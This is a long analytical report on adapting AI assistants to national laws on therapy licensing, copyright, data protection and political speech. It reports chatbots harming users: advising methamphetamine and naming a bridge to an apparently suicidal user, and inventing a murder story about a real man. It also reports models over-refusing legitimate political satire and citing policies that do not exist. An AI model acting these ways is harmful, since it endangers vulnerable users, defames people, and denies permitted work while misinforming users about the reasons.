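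An operator can write most of the lower three rows into its settings in advance, because it knows whether it runs a wellness app or a clinic, and a clinic knows which state its patients live in. A general assistant must infer the user's state, and network addresses are a poor guide to that on mobile phones. If it can't tell, it can give the information in the top two rows at once and ask for the state only if the rest of the answer depends on it.

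The safety information also needs protection from the policy layer itself. A classifier that detected a dose schedule and replaced the whole reply would delete the warning along with the schedule. The fallback message should therefore contain the warning, as in this illustrative version for Illinois:

> I can't plan a dose reduction for you, because in Illinois that takes a licensed professional. Please don't stop suddenly, since that can cause withdrawal symptoms, and the depression may return. Your prescriber or pharmacist can help you come off it safely. If you have thoughts of harming yourself, call or text 988 now.

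Legal questions divide in a similar way. Whether an eviction notice is valid depends on local law, and some places may restrict who can apply that law to a particular tenant's case. But an AI should tell any tenant that ignoring the notice is risky and that the deadline to respond may be short.

### People who can't pay for a professional

The main objection to these laws is that they withhold help from people who have no professional to turn to. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Popular Science reports a national shortage of professional therapy. For someone on a long waiting list, general information may be much less useful than the answers about their own situation that licensing laws restrict.

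Professional bodies also have an interest in these laws. The National Association of Social Workers, whose members would compete with AI therapists, played a key role in advancing the Illinois bill. It acted after reports from people who had believed that an AI therapist was human. Those reports are a good reason to require disclosure but a weaker reason to ban a service that discloses it is an AI. Vermont's list of professionals who may provide mental health services includes some unlicensed psychotherapists, so its rule allows some people without a licence but excludes an AI however well it performs.

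Regulators reply that cheap care can be worse than none. Mario Treto, head of the Illinois licensing department, said residents deserve qualified professionals rather than programs whose responses harm patients. In EIN Presswire's *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law* (2026), Colorado senator Judy Amabile describes some AI models as bad actors that claim to offer low-cost care.

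Researchers have found examples that support this view. In one study, a chatbot acting as a therapist told a researcher posing as a recovering addict to take a small hit of methamphetamine to get through the week. In another, researchers told a therapy chatbot that they had lost their job and asked about tall bridges in New York. It expressed sympathy and named the Brooklyn Bridge. Stanford researchers concluded in 2025 that large language models should not replace therapists, because the models expressed stigma and responded badly to some critical conditions.

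This evidence is serious but doesn't settle the objection. A researcher played the patient in both conversations, so they show what a chatbot can write but not how often real users receive such a reply. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and the models have changed since. More importantly, a chatbot may be much worse than a good therapist but still better than nothing, and tests of single replies can't show whether that is true for people who would otherwise get no help.

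Evidence that AI health advice is good is also incomplete. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians have given feedback on its models' health answers over 600,000 times, and that it tests the model behind ChatGPT Health against criteria that physicians wrote. This is the company's own account, and the feedback and tests measure the quality of answers more than what happens to patients. A user sued OpenAI over dangerous health advice the day before ChatGPT Health launched in the United States.

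Utah is trying to collect better evidence while people use the services. In October 2026 it announced a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI scores photographs of a patient's face and prescribes topical acne medication. Physicians first review every prescription. By the final phase they may review a sample of as little as 10%, but the company can advance only if the AI agrees with physicians 95% of the time and misses none of the cases in which it must stop. This could make care cheaper while tying reduced review to performance. But acne is a much easier case than a suicidal patient, and an independent review found security flaws in the chatbot of Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme.

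Refusing medical and legal questions everywhere is the easiest way for a provider to comply with all these laws, but it would also turn away people in places without such laws. OpenAI counts over 230 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Even if all of Illinois's roughly 13 million residents were among them, a worldwide refusal adopted to satisfy Illinois would turn away about 217 million people elsewhere. The Illinois Act doesn't require such a refusal, since it leaves room for public education.

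Training the refusal into the weights would also affect licensed professionals. The model would refuse, for example, to draft treatment plans for psychologists at a Denver hospital to review, even though Colorado allows this. Without that training, a Chicago clinic could use the same model for the same drafts, but it would need to switch off any feature that labels a client's emotions, because Illinois forbids that even if the therapist checks the label. The hospital and the clinic can share one model if each applies its state's rules in its own settings.

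## Personal data and copyright: when the law reaches the model itself

Licensing laws regulate what a service does with a model, but copyright and data protection law can also apply to what the model contains. If the weights hold a copy of a song or a false claim about a named person, filtering the assistant's answers does not remove it. These laws are therefore the hardest case for the argument that local rules should be kept outside the deep training.

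### Song lyrics inside a model

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine popular German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of a song's lyrics almost verbatim when a user simply asked for them by title.

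On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. The court found unlawful copying both in the model, which had memorised the lyrics, and in ChatGPT's output when it gave them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

OpenAI argued that its models hold statistical patterns, not particular texts. According to the law firm CMS's summary, the court found that it made no difference if the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. The court inferred from the output that the model stored copies, because OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, a simple request reproduced them, and the passages were too long and complex to match by coincidence. GEMA did not have to show which weights held which song. ChatGPT got some words wrong, mostly at the beginnings and ends, but the songs were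 still recognisable.

OpenAI also relied on an exception in European law for text and data mining, which allows copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. By Meese's account, the court applied the exception to building the training dataset but not to the training itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) instead reads the judgment as allowing training if the model memorises nothing. On either reading, OpenAI lost because its model's weights contained memorised works.

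The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. A filter could stop ChatGPT from reproducing the lyrics in its answers, but it would not end the storage. OpenAI might meet that part of the order by running the affected models on servers abroad, a kind of regional block based on the location of the hardware instead of the user.

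The same chamber's next judgment seems to limit that option. In a case against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music, it prohibited four acts involving six compositions. Conventus Law lists them as copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The court applied American law to the American training and rejected the fair use defence. Moving the servers out of Germany would address only the memorisation there. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reported on 31 July that Suno must pay damages.

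The Munich rulings may be overturned. OpenAI appealed and said the court had misunderstood how models work, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Scholars also disagree about the theory. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction.

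### The London judgment on Stable Diffusion

The High Court in London reached the opposite result about a different model on 4 November 2025, a week before the GEMA judgment. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty dropped much of its case before the judgment. It gave up the claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Society for Computers & Law's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* notes that Getty also dropped the copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

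The remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "article" that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The judge, Mrs Justice Smith, accepted that an intangible thing such as an AI model can be an article, according to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. IRIS, a European legal newsletter, quotes her finding that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

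According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich court directly contradicted this in the Suno case, where it compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail and still count as copies. The two courts reached opposite results, but they were deciding different questions. As William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out, Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs. It argued it was enough that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done so in Britain. GEMA, by contrast, had evidence of ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics.

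A Munich court has ruled that a model holds an unlawful copy of a song if it returns the song on request. No British court has ruled on such a model. A future claimant in London who could prove memorisation would benefit from the finding that a model can be an "article". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending.

The same model weights may be lawful on a server in London and unlawful on one in Munich. A system prompt can adapt the model's answers to the reader's country, but it can't change what the weights contain.

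### What the EU's highest court may decide

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle some of this, but its first case on generative AI probably won't address the weights. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says that Google's Gemini copied its news articles, both in training and in answers to users. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his advice to the court on 3 November 2026. The court usually follows such advice but doesn't have to. The judges have begun deliberating and have set no date for a ruling (Cornelißen 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*).

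*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the court not to answer the questions about training because they are hypothetical, as nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. It still concludes, partly provisionally, that the text and data mining exception generally covers training on protected works, provided developers have lawful access and respect opt-outs. That is more favourable to developers than the Munich judgment as Meese describes it. But if the court takes this advice, national courts will go on deciding what the weights contain.

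The Advocate General's advice about answers matters more for filters. Gemini fetches current articles from the web to answer questions about the news. The publisher's right protects an article's wording, not the facts in it. According to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he thinks a chatbot infringes that right if it gets past a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer reuses the wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

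The provider is responsible if such copying is part of its business model, or if it has failed to take suitable measures against it. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) adds that occasional accidents do not determine whether the provider is responsible, and that Szpunar thinks Google probably did not infringe, partly because it seems to have safeguards. On this approach, a good filter would be a large part of a provider's legal defence, even if it sometimes failed. Szpunar does not specify which measures are suitable, but Cornelißen suggests instructions against quoting, limits on the length of copied passages, and a comparison of the answer with the original.

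### Filters for protected text and characters

Anthropic has promised a court to keep such a filter. Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued it in 2023, in part because Claude reproduced their lyrics. In an agreement that a California judge approved in January 2025, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply similar ones to future models. It may change how they work as long as they don't become materially less effective. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate. The agreement did not settle whether training on the lyrics was lawful.

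This is close to what the argument for revisable layers supports. The duty requires a result without prescribing a technique, and it applies to each new model.

Anthropic has not published the details of its filter, but a simple one could work as follows. The developer obtains the protected lyrics, removes punctuation, converts the text to lower case, and stores every run of, say, five consecutive words in an index. The service splits each draft answer into runs of the same length and checks how many are in the index. If a large share of them match, it blocks the answer or asks the model to summarise instead.

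The Munich court treated lyrics with some errors as copies, so a filter that needs exact matches could let through answers that the court would forbid. A 40-word verse contains 36 runs of five words. If the model changes every fifth word, none of those runs match, although 32 of the 40 words are still the songwriter's. Checking runs of three words would catch more, because 16 of the 38 would still match, but three-word runs also occur in ordinary conversation, so the filter would block more innocent answers.

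The filter also misses songs that are not in its index, translations, and a verse that a user collects one line at a time. It can wrongly block a hymn that is out of copyright or a couplet quoted in a review. Some of these errors are easy to fix, since the index can include a copyright expiry date for each country. Others need judgement, because Szpunar asks whether the answer replaces the original for the reader, and counting words only approximates that.

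When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, users could make clips with famous cartoon and film characters unless the owner had asked OpenAI to exclude them. After rights holders objected, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 3 October to give them more detailed control, closer to an opt-in system. OpenAI could hardly have retrained a video model from scratch within days, so it presumably made the change in the filters.

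Later that month CODA, a Japanese association that represents publishers and studios, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works for training without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance, and that letting rights holders object afterwards is no substitute. Blocking characters in the finished clips does not address this complaint, which is about how OpenAI made the model.

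### False statements about real people

The Munich court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong source, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). In Europe, people about whom a chatbot says something false can also use data protection law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. Article 16 gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, and Article 17 a right to have data erased in certain cases, for example if a company processed it unlawfully. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. A company normally has a month to respond to a request. These rules suit a customer database, where an employee can find the record, change it and confirm the change.

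noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has tested them on ChatGPT. In April 2024 it complained for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date. It could block it, but only by blocking other information about the same person too.

In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It told him that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was invented, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

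Holmen's case shows why correction is awkward. As far as anyone knows, no document in the training data called him a murderer, so OpenAI had no false record to delete. The model put the story together from patterns in how people write about crime, along with some true details. Web search corrected the answer by supplying better text when a user asked about him. Without search, the same model could in principle still produce that story or a new one.

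European regulators, like the courts in Munich and London, disagree about whether the law covers a model's weights. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, so people can exercise their rights only over its inputs and outputs. If so, an output filter could satisfy a request for erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, was stricter that December. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant, which regulators must assess case by case. As a last resort, a regulator could order a developer to erase a model it had trained unlawfully.

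### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison in a bribery scandal that he had in fact reported. Another was Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

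The filter evidently matched only the letters of a name, so it blocked true statements about Hood along with the false one and affected everyone who shared a blocked name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer, for example, could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Anyone could also stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting one of the names on it.

The filter also did not remove any information from the model. Users reported that the same names caused no problems through the API, where the filter did not apply. Even in ChatGPT, a question that described a person by office or by a well-known event could bring out the same information, as long as the name never appeared.

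A better filter would check claims instead of names. In Hood's case, a classifier that follows written policies could enforce the rule "Do not state or imply that Brian Hood, the former Australian mayor, was convicted of bribery" and allow everything else. That would probably have met his complaint. But this approach requires a list of people and the accusations they deny, which is itself sensitive personal data, and it would miss any new accusation the model invented.

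### Why the weights are hard to clean

The only sure way to remove the data from a model is to train again from scratch without the documents that contain it. That takes far too much computing to repeat for each request. A developer could collect requests and apply them to its next model, but the old one would keep the data in the meantime.

Unlearning, which uses a short extra round of training, is difficult because no weight is dedicated to a single fact. The weights that help produce a German song also help produce other German verse, so training strongly against the song damages that verse too. If the training is too weak, it may only hide the song.

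*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that simply quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with less precision to save memory, can bring back material that unlearning had only hidden. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision, and 83% after their weights were stored in 4 bits each.

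This happens because quantization rounds the weights, and four bits allow only 16 different values. Suppose these are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.327. Both round to 0.3, so quantization cancels the change. If weights are spread evenly between the permitted values, a shift of 0.015 alters the rounded value in only 0.015 / 0.1 = 15% of cases. Unlearning methods that protect the model's other abilities make small changes to the weights, so rounding usually removes them.

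This matters most for models that anyone can download and compress. A company that runs its own model can choose the precision and test that version before using it. But the result also shows that most of the knowledge was still in the weights when the model appeared to have lost it, and a court that followed the Munich court's reasoning might consider that relevant.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. Neither experiment proves that removal is impossible, and newer methods may do better. But a developer should try to recover the information before telling a regulator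 that it has been erased.

### Which duties a filter can meet

| Duty | Can a layer outside the weights meet it? |
|---|---|
| Don't show users protected lyrics or articles | Largely, and Szpunar's approach would tolerate occasional failures |
| Stop repeating a known false claim about a person | Largely, if the filter recognises the claim and not only the name |
| Give the correct fact instead | Often, by fetching a reliable source |
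| Never invent a new falsehood about anyone | No; better training and web search only make it rarer |
| Keep no copy of a work in the model in Germany | No, though running the model elsewhere might |
| Erase a person's data from the model | Yes on Hamburg's view; no if the model counts as holding personal data |
| Don't train on works without permission | No; the developer has to comply before training |

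An outside layer cannot adequately fulfil legal duties that concern the weights, but this is no reason to train national rules of conduct into the model. Training GPT-4o to refuse requests for the song "Männer" would have left the lyrics in its weights, just as a filter does. Developers can help by excluding works whose owners have opted out and by removing repeated copies, since models memorise a passage more readily the more often it appears in the training text.

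Such a choice has to be made before training and can't vary by country within one model, which is the situation revisable layers were meant to avoid. Following the strictest copyright law everywhere takes little away from users, though. A model that hasn't memorised a song can still discuss it, and can fetch the words from a licensed source in countries where the provider has a licence. Leaving people out of the training text would be a greater loss, because an assistant trained on nothing about politicians or judges would be much less useful and might also be more likely to make things up about them.

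A court can decide years after training that a model contains something unlawful. The provider can then change its filters the same day, but not its weights. If the Munich judgment survives the appeal, a provider in OpenAI's position would have to license the songs, replace the model or keep it out of Germany. A filter would only limit the damage in the meantime.

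## Limits on speech set by governments

A filter is not enough to satisfy copyright and data protection law, because those laws can apply to what a model's weights contain. For limits on political speech, the worry is that a filter works too well, since a provider can use one to do what a government asks, in one country, within hours. The layers that would let a provider obey Brazil's ban on recommending candidates would also let it obey a law against insulting a king.

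### What governments ask for

*That Violates My Policies* (2025), from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examines AI law and policy in the United States, the European Union, China, India, Brazil and South Korea, and the practices of eight AI companies. It ranks South Korea fourth and India fifth of the six for protecting speech. Companies also restrict speech on their own initiative. In February 2024 the think tank found that broad and vague company rules often led six leading systems to limit speech unduly, but by April 2025 some models had become more open.

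China regulates both what AI services say and the models behind them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and do not cover companies that develop AI without offering it to that public. These measures alone would not stop a Chinese developer from offering a less restricted version abroad.

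A provider in China that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. The technical standard for the government's security assessments requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. A crude keyword filter might meet the 95% target but would have difficulty meeting the 5% one, since people also ask harmless questions about the names and places it blocks.

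In July 2025, the chatbot Grok insulted President Erdoğan while faulty instructions were also making it post extremist replies. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and an Ankara court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts. The order dealt with posts already on X but did not stop Grok from writing new ones, so a provider that wanted to avoid another order would have to change what its assistant says in Turkey.

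In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. On 1 March the Indian government issued an advisory, without a new statute, telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. It dropped that demand on 15 March. A developer that began training a rule into its model on 1 March would probably still have been training two weeks later. It was also doubtful whether the advisory was legally binding, so providers had to decide whether to treat it as law.

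German law is older and narrower. Under Section 130 of the criminal code, publicly denying the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the peace can bring up to five years in prison. The law may not cover an answer in a private chat, because nobody else sees it, but a reply that Grok posts on X is public.

Of these rules, the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, depends least on place. Like Brazil's clause on sexual images of candidates, it mostly forbids what many developers already refuse to do regardless of the law. By contrast, if Turkey repealed its insult law, a developer that lets users mock presidents elsewhere would want its assistant to allow it in Turkey too.

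### X's regional limit on Grok's images

In early January 2026 people were using Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. On 14 January X announced a worldwide policy that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. X also said it would block people from generating images of real people in such clothing, but only in places where that is illegal.

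Journalists soon found gaps. The Guardian could still use Grok's separate website to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post the videos on X. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it produced sexualised versions in most attempts, even when the reporters said that the person pictured had not consented.

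These results show that the restrictions did not always work, but they are weaker evidence about the regional block, because neither outlet set out to compare the same request in a country where the image was illegal and one where it was legal. The gap the Guardian found probably arose because people can reach Grok through its account on X, a tab inside X, a separate app and a website, and a company that keeps a rule outside the weights has to add it to each of these. A model trained never to make such images would refuse everywhere, which is a good reason to train in a limit that the developer wants everywhere.

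### What OpenAI says local law may change

In its localisation policy of 6 February 2026, OpenAI promises to mark what local law makes it leave out of responses. The promise covers ChatGPT and the other products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. Each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify any information that localisation adds. Otherwise, localisation can affect language and tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

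This policy is based on the "red-line principles" of the Model Spec, which open with "Human safety and human rights are paramount to OpenAI's mission". Some of these principles apply to every deployment, including versions made for governments, and rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic processes. The promise to be open about important rules covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, though OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow it.

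The Model Spec of October 2025 forbids localisation from overriding anything above the Spec's lowest level of authority "except as it relates to legal compliance". The policy of February 2026 makes no such exception. It says localisation will not override the Spec's binding rules, and it lists objectivity as one of them. If the exception still holds, a law could require a slanted answer, and OpenAI would have to notify the user but not give a balanced answer. If it doesn't hold, OpenAI would have to refuse to comply with some laws.

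Even a simple omission can break the rule on balance. Suppose a user in a country that forbids promoting same-sex marriage asks for the arguments about it, and a good answer contains three in favour and three against. Removing the three in favour leaves only the three against. A notice would warn the user that something is missing, but the answer would still be one-sided. OpenAI could restore the balance by also removing the arguments against, or by declining to answer, but it would then withhold more than the law requires.

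The closest thing to a practical example comes from the United Arab Emirates. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, describes two products. The first is a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned for the Emirati government's own use. A person who worked on the project said the country hopes this chatbot will follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The second is the ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI will continue to offer there. OpenAI will change it only where Emirati law prohibits content, and will tell users when that happens.

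The promise of a notice in every affected response clearly covers the ordinary ChatGPT, but it may not cover the government's version if OpenAI counts that as a service to a state and not its own consumer product. Only the red lines for all deployments would then apply, and none of them specifically covers a chatbot that praises a ruling family. Albergotti relies partly on unnamed sources and describes plans, so the article is evidence of what the parties intended in February, but not of whether the notices work.

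### Refusals that remain when the filters are off

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) has better evidence on where limits are located. In March 2026 the Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with both clouds' content filters switched off. The requests came from Australia, and most of the servers were in the United States. A short system prompt told each model to be helpful and follow the user's instructions exactly.

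The study covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Each place had four targets, such as a named leader, that leader's office, a ruling party or the government as a whole. Every model was asked five times to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target. That made 200 requests per model for each group (2 formats × 4 targets × 5 places × 5 repeats), a few of which failed for technical reasons.

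Across all ten models, the refusal rate averaged 14% for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive one. The rates varied widely between models, according to the Board's figures for eight of them.

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
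| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The two DeepSeek models ran outside DeepSeek's own service, so its hosted filters could not have caused these refusals, which most likely come from the weights. R1 refused roughly 60 of 200 requests about restrictive countries and roughly 8 of 200 about permissive ones. Chinese law alone doesn't explain the gap, because Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, both American, refused as often as R1. The restrictive group also includes four countries besides China, so a high rate for the group doesn't prove that a model protects China in particular.

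Taiwan is a more telling case, because its law leaves people free to criticise the government and so can't explain why some models refused more requests about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive countries. The Oversight Board's separate table for Taiwan seems to have the wrong model names on six rows. For example, it lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing 25% of these requests, although the text gives that model's rate as zero. When the rows are matched to the totals in the text, the 25% belongs to DeepSeek-V3, which refused only about 3% of requests about the other four permissive countries.

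### Whose law the models were applying

The reasons the models gave for refusing are unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticise the King of Thailand, saying that this would violate lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to a monarch, although those laws did not bind a user in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince, once saying that it could not criticise any specific political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

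The models seem to have applied the law of the country the question was about, but a restriction should usually depend on where the user is. Their approach would apply a Thai limit on speech to users everywhere. Thailand has less than 1% of the world's population, so if users were spread evenly, more than 99% of the people affected would live elsewhere.

The flyer request makes this conclusion less certain. It began "There is a protest in" and named the country, which was the only information the model had about the user's location. A model could reasonably guess that someone who wants a flyer for a protest in Thailand is in Thailand and could go to prison for handing it out. Several refusals mentioned the danger to people, and most models refused flyers more often than limericks. A developer that wanted its assistant to be careful could have it write the flyer and add a warning about Thai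 law, which would protect the user without deciding for them.

Board member Nicolas Suzor writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the clear implication is that the models somehow reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. The Oversight Board's report is more cautious. It lists biases in the training text, side effects of alignment training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes, but doesn't identify which applies. Deliberate restrictions are the least likely explanation for Llama and Gemini, since an American company has little reason to stop users in Australia from criticising the King of Cambodia.

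The test also found little or no difference between the two groups of countries in some areas. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government 41% of the time for both groups. They refused 94% of requests to justify or satirise violence for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. Limits that developers probably trained in on purpose, such as political neutrality and a refusal to endorse violence, therefore applied fairly evenly. The uneven results appeared where developers may not have meant to set any limit.

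### A hosted filter and a trained limit compared

DeepSeek's app adds a filter to the model's own restrictions. After the company released R1 in January 2025, users saw the app start to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and show a message that the question was beyond its scope. When Wired journalists ran the same model through another company's servers and on their own computer, the deletions stopped, but the model still avoided some subjects or gave the Chinese government's account of them.

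Together, the two tests show that DeepSeek's censorship is in both the filter and the model itself, but not how much of it is in each. Neither test compared the same model's answers to the same questions with the filter on and off. Wired's test was small and reported no refusal rates, and the Oversight Board used later versions and different questions, so one result cannot be subtracted from the other.

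A foreign company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own servers avoids the deletion step, but the trained refusals are still in the weights. It can train them out if it has the money and the skill. In February 2025 Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts, covering about 300 subjects that Chinese censorship restricts. A customer who only rents the model through an API usually can't retrain it, and may not notice that anything is missing.

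Trained limits also spread to other companies' products, because many companies build their customer service, search and writing tools on the same few models. An operator can't easily override a refusal it doesn't know about. In an article for The Future of Free Speech, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt points to a similar effect from company policy. Many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide, so government pressure in one country can affect users in another.

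On this evidence, a national limit on speech does less damage in a hosted layer than in the weights. The service can confine the limit to that country, if it locates people correctly, and can remove it when the law ends. The Oversight Board makes the same comparison with social media, where companies learned to block a post in one country and leave it up elsewhere. It considers this geo-blocking less restrictive than removing the post for everyone.

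### Cheap compliance is also cheap censorship

Critics can accept all of that and still object that a regional layer makes governments more likely to demand changes and companies less likely to resist them. They argue that a government is more likely to ask for something if it knows that the company can do it in an afternoon, for its territory alone, without annoying users anywhere else. If the company had to either retrain the model for the whole world or leave the country, it would have a strong reason to resist, and foreign users who would lose out would be on its side.

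The layer also makes each new demand easier to meet than the last. A provider might first build it to enforce a rule that most people accept, such as Brazil's temporary ban on AI-made videos of candidates around polling day. For that, the provider needs to know the user's country and to have a classifier that reads written policies, a fallback message and someone who approves new rules. It can then use the same system to enforce a ban on criticising the president by adding one paragraph of policy text.

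Experience with social media supports the concern about motives. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Newsletter 22 January 2026* highlights a report by Turkey's Freedom of Expression Association on how platforms there turned to censorship to protect their commercial interests. AI companies have similar interests. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, a few months before news of the Emirati version appeared. That doesn't prove the investment affected the project, but it gives outsiders less reason to assume that OpenAI would have refused an unreasonable request.

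Retraining a model for one country is no longer very expensive because late fine-tuning is cheap, as the Emirati version shows. Keeping national rules out of the policy layer would therefore not deprive governments of a cheap way to censor. It would only move the censorship into the model's weights, where outsiders can't read it.

### Making the omission visible

OpenAI and the Oversight Board both favour notices that tell users when a government restriction applies. The Board wants them to name the jurisdiction and the restriction, and to cover informal government pressure as well as formal requests. Since 2024, Meta has similarly told users when it removes a post because of a government request. A user who sees "Thai law doesn't allow this answer" knows there is something to look for elsewhere, and a journalist can count such messages.

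The first difficulty is that a government can forbid the notice. A state that punishes criticism of its ruler may not want a chatbot repeatedly telling users that such criticism is punished. OpenAI's promise has no stated exception for that case, so the company would have to break the law, break the promise or withdraw from the country.

A notice can also be wrong. The models in the Board's test cited policies that, as far as the researchers could tell, didn't exist. If the assistant writes its own explanation, users may blame the wrong government or none. Code outside the model should therefore attach the notice when a specific rule applies, and copy the name of the law from that rule. This works when an answer is blocked or a passage is deleted, but not when the emphasis changes. If an answer mentions a protest in its last line instead of its first, there is no omission for a filter to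 record.

### Refusing to enter a market

A company can also stay out of a market. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so it doesn't need to write a layer that satisfies the Interim Measures. Staying out keeps a company from taking part in the censorship and gives a government that wants the product a reason to relax its demands.

If a company leaves a country over its speech laws, users there lose the whole assistant, including the great majority of answers that no law restricts. A student loses help with algebra because of a dispute about politics. These users will probably turn to a local assistant that the government controls more closely. Threatening to leave also has little effect if the company needs the market more than the government needs the company. Smaller countries can be in a worse position than large ones, because a company loses little by leaving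 them.

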